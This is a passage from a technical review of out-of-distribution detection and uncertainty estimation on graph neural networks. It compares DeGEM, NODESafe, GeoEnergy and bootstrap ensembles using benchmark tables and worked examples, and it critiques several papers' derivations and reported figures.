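|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.3 | 48.8 | 76.9 |
| Energy | 72.5 | 48.9 | 76.0 |
| GNNSafe | 64.8 | 48.0 | 80.7 |
| GEBM | 53.6 | 49.9 | 81.4 |
| Dropout, epistemic | 75.9 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
| Ensemble, aleatoric | 76.4 | 51.4 | 81.3 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 76.2 | 57.9 | 81.4 |
| JLDE | 76.9 | 61.2 | 80.8 |

The two methods that average over neighbours score about five points higher than energy on CoraML, which is homophilic, but 8 and 19 points lower on Roman Empire. On Amazon-Ratings, where the classifier is right only 56% of the time, almost none of the methods work. Dropout scores 78.1% on CoraML, which also strengthens the suspicion that its 49.9% in the 2024 comparison was due to a fault, although the networks differ.

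Woodley and colleagues report much lower figures for Roman Empire, with 52.3% for energy and 31.0% for JLDE. JLDE leads here with 76.9%. The same score can come first in one study and tend to rank familiar nodes as less familiar than unfamiliar ones in another, so the order of methods in a single study on a heterophilic graph is weak evidence of which method is better.

### DeGEM, a trained alternative

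DeGEM, from *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs*, avoids both averaging and the classifier's logits, but it requires training a new model. Its encoder collects features from up to five steps away and keeps each distance separate before combining them, so distant nodes can contribute without blurring the node's own features. The encoder learns partly from the class labels and partly from a second task, telling real nodes from nodes with shuffled features. A separate energy function then learns to give low energy to the embeddings of real nodes and high energy to artificial embeddings that it generates.

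The two kinds of training improved detection only when combined. On two homophilic and two heterophilic graphs, energy from an ordinary classifier averaged 76.9%. Training only the energy function in the new way gave 72.2%, and adding only the shuffling task gave 73.9%. Using both gave 87.8%, and also collecting features from several distances raised the average to 95.6%.

The heterophilic tests used Chameleon and two other graphs, Actor and Cornell. With left-out classes, the AUROCs were as follows.

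| Graph | Energy | GNNSafe | DeGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 59.92 | 52.18 | 89.68 |
| Actor | 55.00 | 51.60 | 100.00 |
| Cornell | 69.70 | 68.17 | 90.90 |

Averaging lowers energy's performance by 1.5 to 7.7 points here, much less than the overall drop on these graphs, from 70.0% to 55.2%. Three quarters of that drop comes from the structure tests. In Chameleon's, for instance, averaging took energy from 91.9% to 34.4%. But no edges join the two groups in a structure test, so the mixing described by Ma and colleagues cannot occur. Something else must be responsible, possibly the treatment of nodes without neighbours, so the overall drop overstates the harm done by heterophily itself.

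DeGEM's perfect score on Actor also needs checking. The model classifies only 36% of the known nodes correctly, and it would be strange if embeddings that barely distinguish the known classes separated every withheld node from every known one.

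## Two attempts to stabilise energy: NODESafe and GeoEnergy

NODESafe and GeoEnergy keep the classifier's energy and try to make it more reliable, whereas DeGEM replaces it with a separately trained one. Both address the problem that energy is unbounded and depends on the overall size of a node's logits, which can vary for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

The number of neighbours is one such reason. In the earlier example, the hub with 99 neighbours has an energy of −28.0 and each outer node has −2.4, although their words are equally familiar.

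### How one extreme value distorts an average

NODESafe, from *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2024), keeps GNNSafe's score propagation and adds two terms to the training loss that are meant to prevent extreme energies. A single extreme energy can dominate a neighbourhood average. For example, if a node has an energy of −6 and its three neighbours have energies of −6, −6 and −60, the neighbours' mean is −24, and one round of GNNSafe's rule with α = 0.5 lowers the node's energy to −15.

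This is harmless if all four nodes are ID, because a familiar node only looks more familiar. If all four are OOD, the extreme value helps to hide an unfamiliar node. The derivation in the NODESafe paper covers ID nodes with very low energies and OOD nodes with very high ones. When neighbours belong to the same group, as they always do in the structure test, both kinds of extreme value push the groups further apart. The derivation leaves out the harmful cases, which are ID nodes with very high energies and OOD nodes with very low ones.

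A median would also resist extreme values, without any change to training. In the example, the neighbours' median is −6, so the node's energy would not change. Cai and colleagues describe a similar method, RAGNOR, which compares the length of each node's embedding with a median-based reference from its neighbourhood.

### The two training terms

Let $\lVert z \rVert$ be the length of a node's logit vector, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared logits, and let $s$ be the plain sum of its logits. NODESafe's two terms are

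$$L_{\text{bound}} = \frac{\text{variance of } \lVert z \rVert}{\text{mean of } \lVert z \rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{\text{variance of } s}{\text{mean of } s}.$$

The variances and means are computed across nodes. The bound term pushes the logit vectors towards a common length. The uniform term pushes the sums of their entries towards a common value, which discourages the network from adding a different constant to each node's logits. By default, the bound term has a weight of 0.999 and the uniform term 0.001.

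Equal logit lengths alone would not make energy reliable. Logits of (2.83, 2.83) and (2.83, −2.83) both have a length of 4. The first node is undecided between two classes and the second has an MSP of 99.7%, yet the undecided node has the lower energy (−3.52 against −2.83). The logits sum to 5.66 for the first node and 0 for the second, so the uniform term would discourage this difference.

With only two classes, however, energy, MSP and entropy could not distinguish OOD nodes from ID nodes if every node satisfied both terms perfectly. For example, if every node's logit vector had a length of 4 and a sum of 4, it could only be (4, 0) or (0, 4), which give identical scores. Detection therefore depends on OOD nodes breaking the pattern that training imposes on ID nodes.

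The NODESafe paper also gives limits on the energy of logit vectors with a common length $M$, and its lower limit, $-\log C - M/\sqrt{C}$, is wrong. For two classes and a length of 4, it equals −3.52, but logits of (4, 0) have an energy of −4.02. The proof covers only vectors whose logits are all equal, and energy can be lower when one logit dominates. Since no logit can exceed $M$, equal lengths still bound the energy, with a correct but looser lower limit of $-\log C - M$.

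### The reported reduction of 28.4%

The paper's main result is a 28.4% reduction in FPR95 (the share of OOD nodes accepted) on structure tests, compared with GNNSafe and without OOD training data.

| Structure test | Energy | GNNSafe | NODESafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.7 | 73.2 | 25.6 |
| CiteSeer | 87.6 | 74.7 | 57.9 |
| PubMed | 78.9 | 44.6 | 23.8 |
| Average | 85.1 | 64.2 | 35.8 |

The 28.4 is a difference in percentage points; in relative terms, the average fell by 44%. More than half of the improvement comes from Cora, where the rate fell by 47.5 points. The average reduction was 18 points for altered features and about 7 points for left-out classes. On arXiv split by date, the reduction was only 2.7 points.

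NODESafe raised GNNSafe's average AUROC from 91.3% to 94.4% on Cora and from 66.8% to 90.0% on Twitch. But on the Russian graph, one of Twitch's three foreign graphs, AUROC fell from 87.9% to 79.4%, and the share of users accepted as familiar rose from 44% to 90%. GNNSafe's Twitch results vary greatly with the random start, so a single figure for each graph is weak evidence.

The PubMed baseline may also be unreliable. GNNSafe's listed AUROC on PubMed's structure test, 87.52%, is identical to its figure for Cora. The figures for GNNSafe++, the variant trained on known OOD nodes, also match, at 90.62%, which suggests a copying error. In the 2026 rerun, GNNSafe scored about 92% on the PubMed test, which would cut the lead of NODESafe, at 94.13%, from 6.6 points to about 2.

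### Tests on more graphs

The original NODESafe experiments did not include the Amazon or Coauthor graphs. *What Information Matters?* (2026) adds both. It reports new runs of NODESafe and GNNSafe but copies its figures for energy. The results below are averages over the shifts tested on each graph.

| Graph | AUROC, energy | AUROC, GNNSafe | AUROC, NODESafe | FPR95, GNNSafe | FPR95, NODESafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
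| Cora | 83.09 | 91.20 | 93.35 | 50.53 | 29.23 |
| CiteSeer | 78.26 | 84.89 | 87.80 | 60.85 | 53.38 |
| PubMed | 79.25 | 93.82 | 91.08 | 37.71 | 50.17 |
| Amazon Photo | 96.73 | 97.99 | 97.84 | 3.24 | 3.69 |
| Coauthor CS | 96.64 | 98.98 | 99.02 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 64.20 | 70.58 | 71.36 | 87.90 | 86.45 |

On Cora, NODESafe lowered FPR95 by 21.3 points, almost the same as the 21.6 points in the original results. On Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS, it beat plain energy by 1.1 and 2.4 points of AUROC, but GNNSafe had already achieved nearly all of that gain, leaving little room for more.

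On PubMed, the rerun contradicts the original result. For structure and features together, FPR95 fell from 39.3% to 22.9% in the 2024 figures but rose from 37.7% to 50.2% in the rerun. The strengths of the two terms may explain some of the difference, because the original experiments considered 25 combinations of settings, and a combination that suits one graph may not suit another.

In a controlled test by Cai and colleagues, NODESafe had no advantage. They generated graphs of 1,200 nodes with three known classes and replaced a random half of the test nodes with nodes from new classes. Averaged over three edge patterns, MSP accepted 89.7% of the OOD nodes, energy 91.4%, GNNSafe 91.6% and NODESafe 92.6%. Random scores would accept 95%. The first three scores use the same trained network and NODESafe uses its own, so a gap of one point is not meaningful. The OOD nodes were also scattered among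 familiar ones, which disadvantages any method that averages over neighbours.

### What each NODESafe term contributes

The NODESafe paper reports AUROCs with each term removed. GNNSafe is the version with neither.

| Version | Cora, average | Twitch | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 91.25 | 66.82 | 71.06 |
| Bound term only | 92.57 | 86.23 | 71.86 |
| Uniform term only | 69.25 | 65.42 | 61.54 |
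| Both terms | 94.39 | 89.99 | 72.44 |

The bound term helps by itself and accounts for most of the improvement on Twitch. The uniform term is harmful by itself, and on Cora it leaves the AUROC 22 points below GNNSafe's and 14 points below that of plain energy. The paper suggests that the network can't control shifts in the logits without a limit on their length.

Another possible cause is the formula itself. The uniform term divides the variance of the logit sums by their mean, which can be close to zero or negative. If two nodes have logit sums of −1 and −3, the variance is 1 and the mean is −2, so the term equals −0.5. Spreading the sums out to 0 and −4 lowers the term to −2, so training would push the variance up, although the term is meant to reduce it. Dividing by a positive quantity, such as the mean length, would avoid this.

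The ablation also does not show whether NODESafe works by preventing extreme values from spreading. All the versions average scores over neighbours, so a better starting score could produce the same gains. The networks also differ in other ways. On CiteSeer's structure test, accuracy on known classes was 69.9% for NODESafe and 64.9% for GNNSafe. On Cora, NODESafe reached its lowest validation loss after 61 passes through the training data instead of 148. Stopping an ordinary GCN equally early would show how much of the gain comes from shorter training.

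An older method, LogitNorm, also aims to control the length of the logits, but it helped less. It divides each logit vector by its length before computing the loss, so the loss no longer depends on the original length and doesn't discourage differences in length between nodes. Combined with GNNSafe's averaging, LogitNorm reached 88.3% on Cora's structure test, compared with 94.1% for NODESafe, and on Twitch it lowered GNNSafe's AUROC to 57.5%.

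### GeoEnergy separates length from direction

Wang, Yang and colleagues proposed GeoEnergy at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It concerns the last step of the network, which computes logits from a node's embedding. Leaving out biases, each logit is

$$z_c = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert w_c \rVert \cos\theta_c,$$

where $h$ is the node's embedding after averaging over neighbours, $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$, and $\theta_c$ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

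According to Wang, Yang and colleagues, embeddings of the same class tend to point in the same direction, so direction helps identify the class. Energy depends on both the direction and the length of an embedding. The following example has two classes, each with a weight vector of length 1.

| Node | Length of embedding | Cosines | Logits | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 0.9, 0.1 | (4.5, 0.5) | −4.5 |
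| Unfamiliar, short embedding | 5 | 0.4, 0.3 | (2.0, 1.5) | −2.5 |
| Unfamiliar, long embedding | 20 | 0.4, 0.3 | (8.0, 6.0) | −8.1 |

Neither unfamiliar node points clearly towards a known class. Energy correctly ranks the short one as less familiar than the familiar node, but wrongly ranks the long one as more familiar.

GeoEnergy divides each class's weight vector by its length and leaves the embeddings' lengths unchanged. This corrects differences in energy caused by some classes having longer weight vectors than others. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of lengths 1 and 3, and a typical node of each class has an embedding of length 5, with a cosine of 0.9 to its own class's weight vector and 0.1 to the other's. The nodes' energies are −4.5 and −13.5, so nodes of the first class look much less familiar. After the division, both have an energy of −4.5.

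The division does not by itself solve the problem of long embeddings. All the weight vectors in the table already have a length of 1, so GeoEnergy would not change the three energies. If the method makes nodes with long embeddings easier to detect, the improvement must come from unequal weight vectors or from training the network with the normalised weights.

### Whether GeoEnergy needs retraining

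Wang, Yang and colleagues say that existing energy-based networks can use GeoEnergy without retraining, and Cai and colleagues repeat this in their survey. The arithmetic supports the claim, because anyone with the saved weights can divide them by their lengths and recompute the logits, although the saved logits alone are not enough.

But the new logits can change the predicted class. With the same weight lengths of 1 and 3, an embedding of length 5 with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 has original logits of (2.5, 4.5) and new logits of (2.5, 1.5). A practitioner can keep the classifier's original predictions by using the new logits only for the OOD score.

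Wang, Yang and colleagues say that GeoEnergy gives "sharper intra-class alignment", which is harder to reconcile with a frozen network than the other reported benefits. If this phrase refers to the directions of the embeddings, training with normalised weights could produce the effect, but changing the output weights after training cannot, because the embeddings stay the same.

They also report consistent improvements across benchmarks and types of shift. Neither Cai and colleagues' tests nor the comparison in *What Information Matters?* included GeoEnergy, so they don't show how it would rank against NODESafe.

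### Fair comparisons with MSP and entropy

NODESafe changes the classifier, so it is not post-hoc. It needs no OOD examples and adds almost no training time: on ogbn-arxiv, one pass through the training data took 0.060 seconds, compared with 0.058 for GNNSafe. The extra terms worked better when added after the network had learned to classify well, so fine-tuning an existing classifier might be enough. Fine-tuning could still change its predictions, and on ogbn-arxiv NODESafe was about two points less accurate than GNNSafe on known classes.

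MSP and entropy might also benefit from NODESafe's training, because its bound term stretches or shrinks the logits, which changes both scores. The uniform term shifts all of a node's logits equally, which has no direct effect on either. The MSP results listed beside NODESafe don't test for this benefit, because they come from an ordinary GCN and use no averaging over neighbours. A fair test would compute MSP, entropy and energy from the same NODESafe network and average all three in the same way. GeoEnergy needs a similar control, because dividing the class weights also changes the softmax probabilities.

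### Extreme features remain a problem

Neither method removes the cause of energy's failure on extreme features. NODESafe evens out the lengths of the logits during training but does not cap them afterwards, and GeoEnergy deliberately keeps the embedding's length. A corrupted node can therefore still have very large logits with either method, and only a safeguard such as GEBM's Gaussian penalty would outweigh them.

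NODESafe's feature tests do not cover this case. They blend real nodes' features, so every value stays within the range of the original data. Normally distributed noise would be a much harder test.

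## The 2026 test of what ensemble disagreement measures

If ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, it should shrink as the data grow. In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues tested this by training models on growing graphs and measuring whether the models' epistemic uncertainty fell. A benchmark on one fixed graph can't test this because the amount of data never changes.

### Growing a graph without changing the problem

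The nodes of a graph depend on one another, unlike independent data such as photographs, so Meneghini and colleagues treat the whole graph as a single observation and add data by enlarging it. They start with 500 nodes, keep all existing edges and labels at each enlargement, and retrain the models at every size. As the graph grows, the average epistemic uncertainty should fall towards zero, leaving only aleatoric uncertainty, and the predictions should approach those of the best possible classifier.

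The test makes sense only if the small graph is typical of the process that generated the large one, and many processes don't meet this condition. Suppose a process gives every node five neighbours on average, whatever the size of the graph. In a graph of 10,000 nodes, any two nodes share an edge with a probability of about 0.05%, so the first 500 nodes each have on average only 0.25 neighbours among themselves. In a 500-node graph generated directly, they would each have five. Going from the small graph to the large one would therefore change the problem as well as the amount of data. A projective process meets the condition, because cutting a large graph down to its first 500 nodes gives the same distribution of graphs as generating 500 nodes directly.

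Meneghini and colleagues used two projective processes to generate graphs. Both give each node a hidden position between 0 and 1, which influences its edges, its 12 noisy features and which of seven classes it belongs to. In the first process, two nodes at distance $d$ share an edge with probability $e^{-15d}$, which is 22% at a distance of 0.1. The second divides the nodes into seven blocks, with edge probabilities of about 85% within a block and 2% between blocks. Each process produced 20 sequences of graphs that grew in six steps from 500 to 10,000 nodes. They labelled 5% of the nodes for training, so the number of labels grew from 25 to 500.

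These graphs are much denser than real ones. In the first process, the average number of neighbours grows from 62 to 1,245, compared with 5.4 in CoraML. An old paper in a citation network gains few edges as the network grows, so evidence about it should accumulate more slowly. Meneghini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't run this test on the standard real graphs, because nobody can draw larger versions of them from the same process.

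### Evidential models

The epistemic uncertainty of the Graph Posterior Network and its variants stayed roughly constant as the graphs grew. The cause is the training loss, which rewards fitting the labels and, with a weight $\lambda$, keeping the distribution over class probabilities spread out. Meneghini and colleagues derive the distribution that minimises this loss with unlimited data. If a node belongs to class $c$ with probability $p_c$, the best amount of evidence for that class is $p_c/\lambda$, so the total evidence is $1/\lambda$.

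With $\lambda = 0.001$, the total is 1,000 units whether the graph has 500 nodes or 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on a setting the researcher chose. The setting also affects aleatoric uncertainty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a node that certainly belongs to one of seven classes gets 10 units of evidence, and the predicted probability of that class is only $(1+10)/(7+10)$, or 65%.

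Zhao's evidential model behaved better because its target adds evidence for every labelled node nearby. In the first process, a node has about three labelled neighbours at the smallest graph size and 62 at the largest. Each neighbour adds 0.24 units, so the node's target evidence rises from 0.7 to 15. Epistemic uncertainty fell but was still substantial at 10,000 nodes. The model also uses dropout, which can keep predictions varying no matter how much data there is.

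The derivation is stronger evidence than the experiment. All variants of the Graph Posterior Network shared one set of hyperparameters, and some barely learned the task. On the first process, the original was 56% accurate and one variant was 16% accurate, compared with 14% for guessing.

### What a standard ensemble leaves out

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, gets seven heads, and estimates the probability of heads as 0.7. Repeating the calculation gives the same answer every time, so the estimates never disagree, even though ten flips are too few to be sure. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, instead draws ten flips at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate. The new estimates typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.15. With 1,000 flips, they would differ by only about 0.015, so their spread measures how uncertain the estimate is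 given the data.

A standard deep ensemble is closer to repeating the calculation, because its members all learn from the same graph and labels. If a word looks typical of one topic only by chance in the sample, every member can learn the same mistake and agree on it.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the disagreement in a bootstrap ensemble into two parts, one from resampling the data and one from random training. A standard ensemble captures only the training part. They prove that, for independent data and under strong assumptions, the total disagreement in a bootstrap ensemble approaches the correct Bayesian value, which is inversely proportional to the amount of data.

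The omission may matter little in some settings. On four image and text datasets, Jain and Bates found that the resampling part was 11% to 66% as large as the training part. They conclude that standard ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty on these datasets.

There is less reason to trust the training part on graphs. Vieira and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict traffic speeds on a road network where only some nodes were labelled with known speeds. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at the labelled nodes, where it should have been lowest. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats nearby nodes as similar, was more uncertain farther from the labelled nodes and gave much better probabilistic predictions.

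### Resampling a graph

A bootstrap for graphs has to produce new graphs that could plausibly have come from the same process. Meneghini and colleagues do this as follows:

1. For each node, find the 20 most similar other nodes.
2. Estimate the probability of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ from how often nodes similar to $i$ link to $j$, and nodes similar to $j$ link to $i$. If the shares are 6 of 20 and 4 of 20, the probability is the average of 30% and 20%, or 25%.
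3. Draw every possible edge at random with its estimated probability.
4. Repeat until there are 25 graphs, and train four networks with different random starts on each.

Disagreement among the four networks trained on the same graph measures uncertainty from training, and disagreement between the averages for different graphs measures uncertainty from the data. All 25 graphs have the same nodes, features and labels, so comparing them leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having seen only these labels.

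### Ensembles on growing graphs

The standard ensembles, with ten networks each, showed no consistent fall in disagreement on either process, but the bootstrap ensembles did. The table shows how much the bootstrap ensembles' disagreement fell between 500 and 10,000 nodes. It also shows the accuracy of both kinds of ensemble on the first process, averaged over the six sizes. APPNP is a network that computes class scores from each node's own features and then averages them along the edges.

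| Network | Fall, first process | Fall, second process | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94% | 94% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| APPNP | 91% | 92% | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| Graph attention | 61% | 34% | 73.1% | 93.1% |

If disagreement were inversely proportional to the number of nodes, making the graph twenty times larger would reduce it by 95%. The GCN and APPNP results are close to that, although Jain and Bates's theorem doesn't cover graphs. Disagreement fell less with graph attention, and unevenly on the second process, mainly because differences caused by randomness in training persisted.

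The accuracies suggest that resampling may not be the only difference between the ensembles. At 10,000 nodes, the resampled graphs have almost the same density and homophily as the originals, so networks trained on one of them should disagree about as much as networks trained on the original graph. Jain and Bates found this on images and text, where the two amounts of disagreement differed by 2% to 16%. On the growing graphs, the gap widened with size, but the standard ensembles were also up to 20 points less accurate, so they may have trained less well.

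The bootstrap ensembles also had an advantage they would not have on a real graph. The resampling used the nodes' hidden positions, which strongly influence the classes, to find similar nodes.

Meneghini and colleagues call the bootstrap ensembles "candidate" solutions because falling disagreement meets only the first requirement. To check the predictions themselves, they compared the spread of each ensemble's predictions with the spread across networks trained on fresh graphs from the true process. On the first process, the distance between the two spreads (0 means identical) stayed near 0.21 for GCNs and 0.29 for APPNP, and rose from 0.45 to 0.62 for graph attention. If both spreads were shrinking towards the same correct prediction, the distance should approach 0. The ensembles may be converging on slightly wrong predictions, or the networks trained on fresh graphs may still disagree.

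### The same models as OOD detectors

Meneghini and colleagues also used the models' total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as OOD scores on real graphs. They tested left-out classes in the transductive setting. In the noise tests, they replaced the features of one node at a time, so its neighbours kept their original features. These are the AUROCs on PubMed, in percent. CUQ-GCN is an evidential model that estimates densities from a GCN's embeddings.

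| Model | Left-out class: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Normal noise: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUQ-GCN | 71.7 | 71.7 | 59.1 | 93.6 | 85.8 | 94.5 |
| Graph Posterior Network | 73.0 | 73.0 | 76.9 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 64.2 |
| Zhao's full model | 60.7 | 61.1 | 50.7 | 44.7 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| Standard GCN ensemble | 72.8 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 37.5 |
| Bootstrap GCN ensemble | 61.8 | 62.6 | 56.8 | 26.1 | 6.0 | 78.0 |

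No type of uncertainty was best in every test. Epistemic uncertainty was the best score on the left-out class for only three of the nine evidential models tested, but it was the best for all nine under normally distributed noise. As in the 2024 comparison, individual networks were highly confident about noisy nodes but often predicted different classes, so disagreement between them did better.

On the other citation and co-purchase graphs, the GCN ensembles scored as follows.

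| Graph | Left-out classes: standard, total | Standard, epistemic | Bootstrap, total | Bootstrap, epistemic | Normal noise: standard, epistemic | Bootstrap, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 84.8 | 81.0 | 76.6 | 68.3 | 54.0 | 98.3 |
| CiteSeer | 82.9 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 35.5 | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| Amazon Computers | 72.7 | 78.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 75.9 | 81.9 |
| Amazon Photo | 84.7 | 83.9 | 73.9 | 49.7 | 59.0 | 79.1 |
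| ogbn-arxiv | 66.7 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 55.8 |

The bootstrap GCNs passed the growth test, but their disagreement detected left-out classes less well than that of the standard ensembles on all six graphs, including PubMed. The same was true of APPNP. With graph attention, the two ensembles were nearly level on four graphs, and on Amazon Photo the bootstrap raised the AUROC from 70.3% to 81.0%. (The two co-authorship graphs are missing here because the standard ensembles' results for left-out classes are identical on both, probably through a copying error.)

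Part of the loss may come from damage to the graphs. Real nodes have no known positions, so the resampling measured similarity by shared neighbours, which works poorly on sparse graphs. Homophily fell from 81% to 56% on CoraML and from 71% to 33% on CiteSeer. On Amazon Photo it fell only from 84% to 78%, yet the GCNs' epistemic score dropped by 34 points, so lost homophily probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

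### Detecting the unfamiliar and measuring ignorance

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty and detecting OOD inputs are different tasks in principle. Unlimited training data would determine a model's weights exactly and eliminate its epistemic uncertainty, but OOD inputs would still exist. When the team trained a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks on increasing amounts of data, its uncertainty became less useful for OOD detection.

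*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ideal score for each task. For OOD detection, it is the ratio of an input's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the training distribution. Suppose one kind of paper makes up 1% of the training data, 10% of one OOD set and 0.1% of another. Its ideal score is 10 in the first test and 0.1 in the second, even though the classifier's epistemic uncertainty about it is the same in both.

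The ideal score for measuring ignorance is regret, the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Computing regret requires the true class probabilities, so Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled. If 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% a dog, but the model predicts 90% cat and 10% dog, its regret under logarithmic loss is 0.31.

The 2026 test ranked 14 methods on both tasks and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each, the correlation was 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. On photographs of faces labelled by age, it was 0.64 and 0.47. Random variation doesn't explain the difference between the rankings, because repeating the training gave nearly the same ranking by regret.

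A method can therefore score well on an OOD benchmark by measuring something other than ignorance, such as distance from the labelled nodes. A method that does measure ignorance can also be penalised. If a rare but known topic has only two labelled papers, the model has very little information about the topic's other papers, but the benchmark counts a warning about them as a false alarm because the topic is in-distribution.

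Researchers have reasonable grounds for using OOD detection as a proxy. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for measuring uncertainty, calls an input from an unseen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance". If a model has never seen a topic, a score that gives papers on it low uncertainty has missed an obvious gap. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) likewise treats strong OOD detection as a sign of good epistemic uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds some empirical support. In its image tests, disagreement separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs more reliably than two other epistemic measures, though the result may depend on the type of distribution shift.

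The argument from unlimited data is also weaker than it looks. More papers on known topics provide little information about an unknown one, so a model could reasonably stay uncertain about it no matter how much data it gets. Li and colleagues trained only a linear layer on fixed features, and its predictions are fixed everywhere once the known classes determine its weights. A Gaussian process, by contrast, can stay uncertain far from its labelled examples, however many it has elsewhere. The growth test doesn't cover this case, because all its test nodes come from the same process as the training nodes.

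The reply supports OOD detection as a necessary test, which a good measure of ignorance should pass but other scores can pass too. On images, the OOD results agree with the growth argument about evidential models, which *probly* found to be among the worst OOD detectors. On graphs, the two disagree, because the Graph Posterior Network's epistemic uncertainty does not shrink as it should and averages only 0.000005 on PubMed, yet it found the left-out class better than the model's other score did.

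A more direct test would keep one class withheld as the graph grows. Epistemic uncertainty should then fall for the known classes and stay high for the withheld one.
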